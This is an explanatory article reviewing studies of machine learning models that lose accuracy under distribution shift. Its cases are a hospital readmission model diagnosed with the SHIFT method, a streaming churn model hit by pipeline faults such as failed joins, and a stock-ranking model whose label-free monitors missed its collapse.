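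### A readmission model at a second hospital

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmission and applied it to records from a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average, and the study traced part of that drop to its source.

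To explain the drop, they used a procedure called SHIFT. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on patients with features x at the old hospital, Z₁(x) the same at the new one, and E₀ and E₁ averages over the patients of each hospital. The change in the overall loss is

(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in round brackets comes from the new mix of patients, and the rest comes from a change in outcomes among patients with the same features. Averages can hide a group that suffers much more than others, so SHIFT looks for such groups:

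1. Use part of the data to find the group of patients that each kind of change appears to harm most.
2. Use the remaining data to test whether the harm in that group exceeds a limit set in advance.
3. If it does, test whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the harm.

For the readmission model, SHIFT found that the change in inputs had reduced the model's accuracy by 15.4 percent in a group making up 41.8 percent of the new patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was one feature, the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues suspected that the feature's meaning had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently.

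After they corrected the feature, the test for harm from the new mix of inputs was no longer significant. This diagnosis is stronger than most because they changed the suspected cause and observed the result. The faulty feature affected both P(X) and P(Y|X), so one difference in data processing looked like two shifts. The diagnosis required the hospitals' labels and a person to inspect the extraction procedure.

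A model that predicted public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7 percent of its accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT identified demographic variables as an adequate explanation. Updating the model only for the affected group and those variables gave an AUROC of 0.748 across the population, compared with 0.730 when the researchers retrained it for everyone and 0.692 without an update. The intervals for the two updated models overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

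SHIFT does not require a causal graph, but this limits what its explanations can establish. It keeps any candidate explanation that the data do not reject, so several wrong ones can remain when the dataset is small. Demographics may also be a proxy for an unrecorded difference between the states, such as their insurance rules.

### Real inactivity or a failed join

Faults in data processing are also common inside a single company. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish the true features X from the recorded features X*. At a music streaming service, recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because the software fails to join the table of users to the table of listening events and fills the gap with zeros. Users who stop listening are more likely to cancel their subscriptions, but a failed join doesn't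 affect whether users cancel.

The two causes call for different ways of estimating accuracy without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users has changed, while a method based on optimal transport assumes that the users are the same but their records have been altered. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes in real data and measured each method's error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1.

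| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption about the cause of the shift was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the method was less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed.

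The proposed remedy uses information that the inputs lack. Pipeline software can record whether each join succeeded and how old each stored value is. The method applies the same faults to old labelled data, reweights those data to match the new users on unaffected features, and runs the model on them to estimate its accuracy. When fields went missing in the streaming data, the average error in these estimates was about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for importance weighting.

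They illustrated the method on 12 weeks of real subscription data, into which they injected five faults. The model scores each subscription seven days before it expires, and a user counts as lost after 30 days without renewing, so labels arrive 37 days after scoring. A large alarm was a poor guide to which fault mattered. In week 6, the user-profile join failed for many users and raised a large alarm, but repairing it would have helped little, while repairing a changed payment code would have helped most.

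In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The fall was present in the data before the researchers added any faults, and the share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before. The cause of the fall is unknown. A price change or a rival's offer could make users with the same recorded activity more likely to leave, but so could a change in something about the users that was not recorded. The method estimates performance using the old relation between features and labels, so its estimates do not reflect a change in that relation.

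### A stock-ranking model

In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) studied a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks by expected return. Sanderink tested it on historical data from 2016 to early 2025 rather than in live trading, and measured its skill as the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is zero for a model with no skill.

For 90-day forecasts, the average correlation was about −0.07 in 2021 and about zero in 2024, two periods when investors' preferences among these stocks changed quickly. Market volatility did not predict the collapse. Many funds trade less when prices swing widely, but a rule of this kind identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

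Pooling the model's uncertainty about individual stocks did little better, at about 0.55. Monitors that used actual returns scored higher. One that tracked completed forecasts reached 0.721, and another that checked forecasts against returns from only the first part of the forecast period reached 0.796. On predefined market breaks, this second monitor raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed results.

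Sanderink proves a version of the limit on label-free monitors and also tests it on images. The pooled uncertainty score detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955 in batches of 10,000. When only the labels changed, its AUROC was exactly 0.500.

The score of 0.55 for stocks is harder to interpret. P(Y|X) may have changed while the distribution of the inputs did not, but the inputs may also have shifted undetected because each daily sample has at most 100 stocks, which move together. Sanderink acknowledges that this correlation weakens the signal.

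Detecting the failures did not make the strategy more profitable. Over the full period, the complete system, which stopped trading after poor results, had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the model alone. The largest loss during crises fell only from 7.4 to 6.7 percent. The underlying model also missed the minimum skill Sanderink had set in advance for the final test period, so the study is stronger evidence about how the monitors compare than about how to trade.

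### Failures that nobody counts

Records of failures include only the failures that someone noticed, which makes detectable shifts look more common than they are. Suppose half of all harmful shifts change the inputs and half do not, and that teams discover 90 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second. Nine out of ten recorded failures would then involve a change in the inputs. A team that trusted this record might decide that an input monitor was enough, although the monitor would miss half of all harmful shifts.

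The recorded cause of a failure is usually inferred too. Investigators look for explanations among the variables and systems they can inspect, so they find a faulty join more readily than an unrecorded change in people's behaviour. They can confirm a processing fault by repairing it and checking whether the model's performance recovers, as in the readmission case, but they can't reverse a change in a population's behaviour to run the same test.

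Label errors can also make a working model appear to fail or hide a real failure. Leest and colleagues note that a change in how outcomes are defined or recorded alters a model's measured performance, but their method does not cover such changes. For instance, if the streaming service stopped recording some cancellations, correct predictions of those cancellations would count as false alarms.

A better estimate of how often models fail silently would require labeled cases from systems that have raised no alarm. If a model used to be 80 percent accurate, a drop of about five points in a random sample of 300 cases would be about two standard errors. Repeating this check across many deployed models would give a count of failures that does not depend on which ones people happened to notice.
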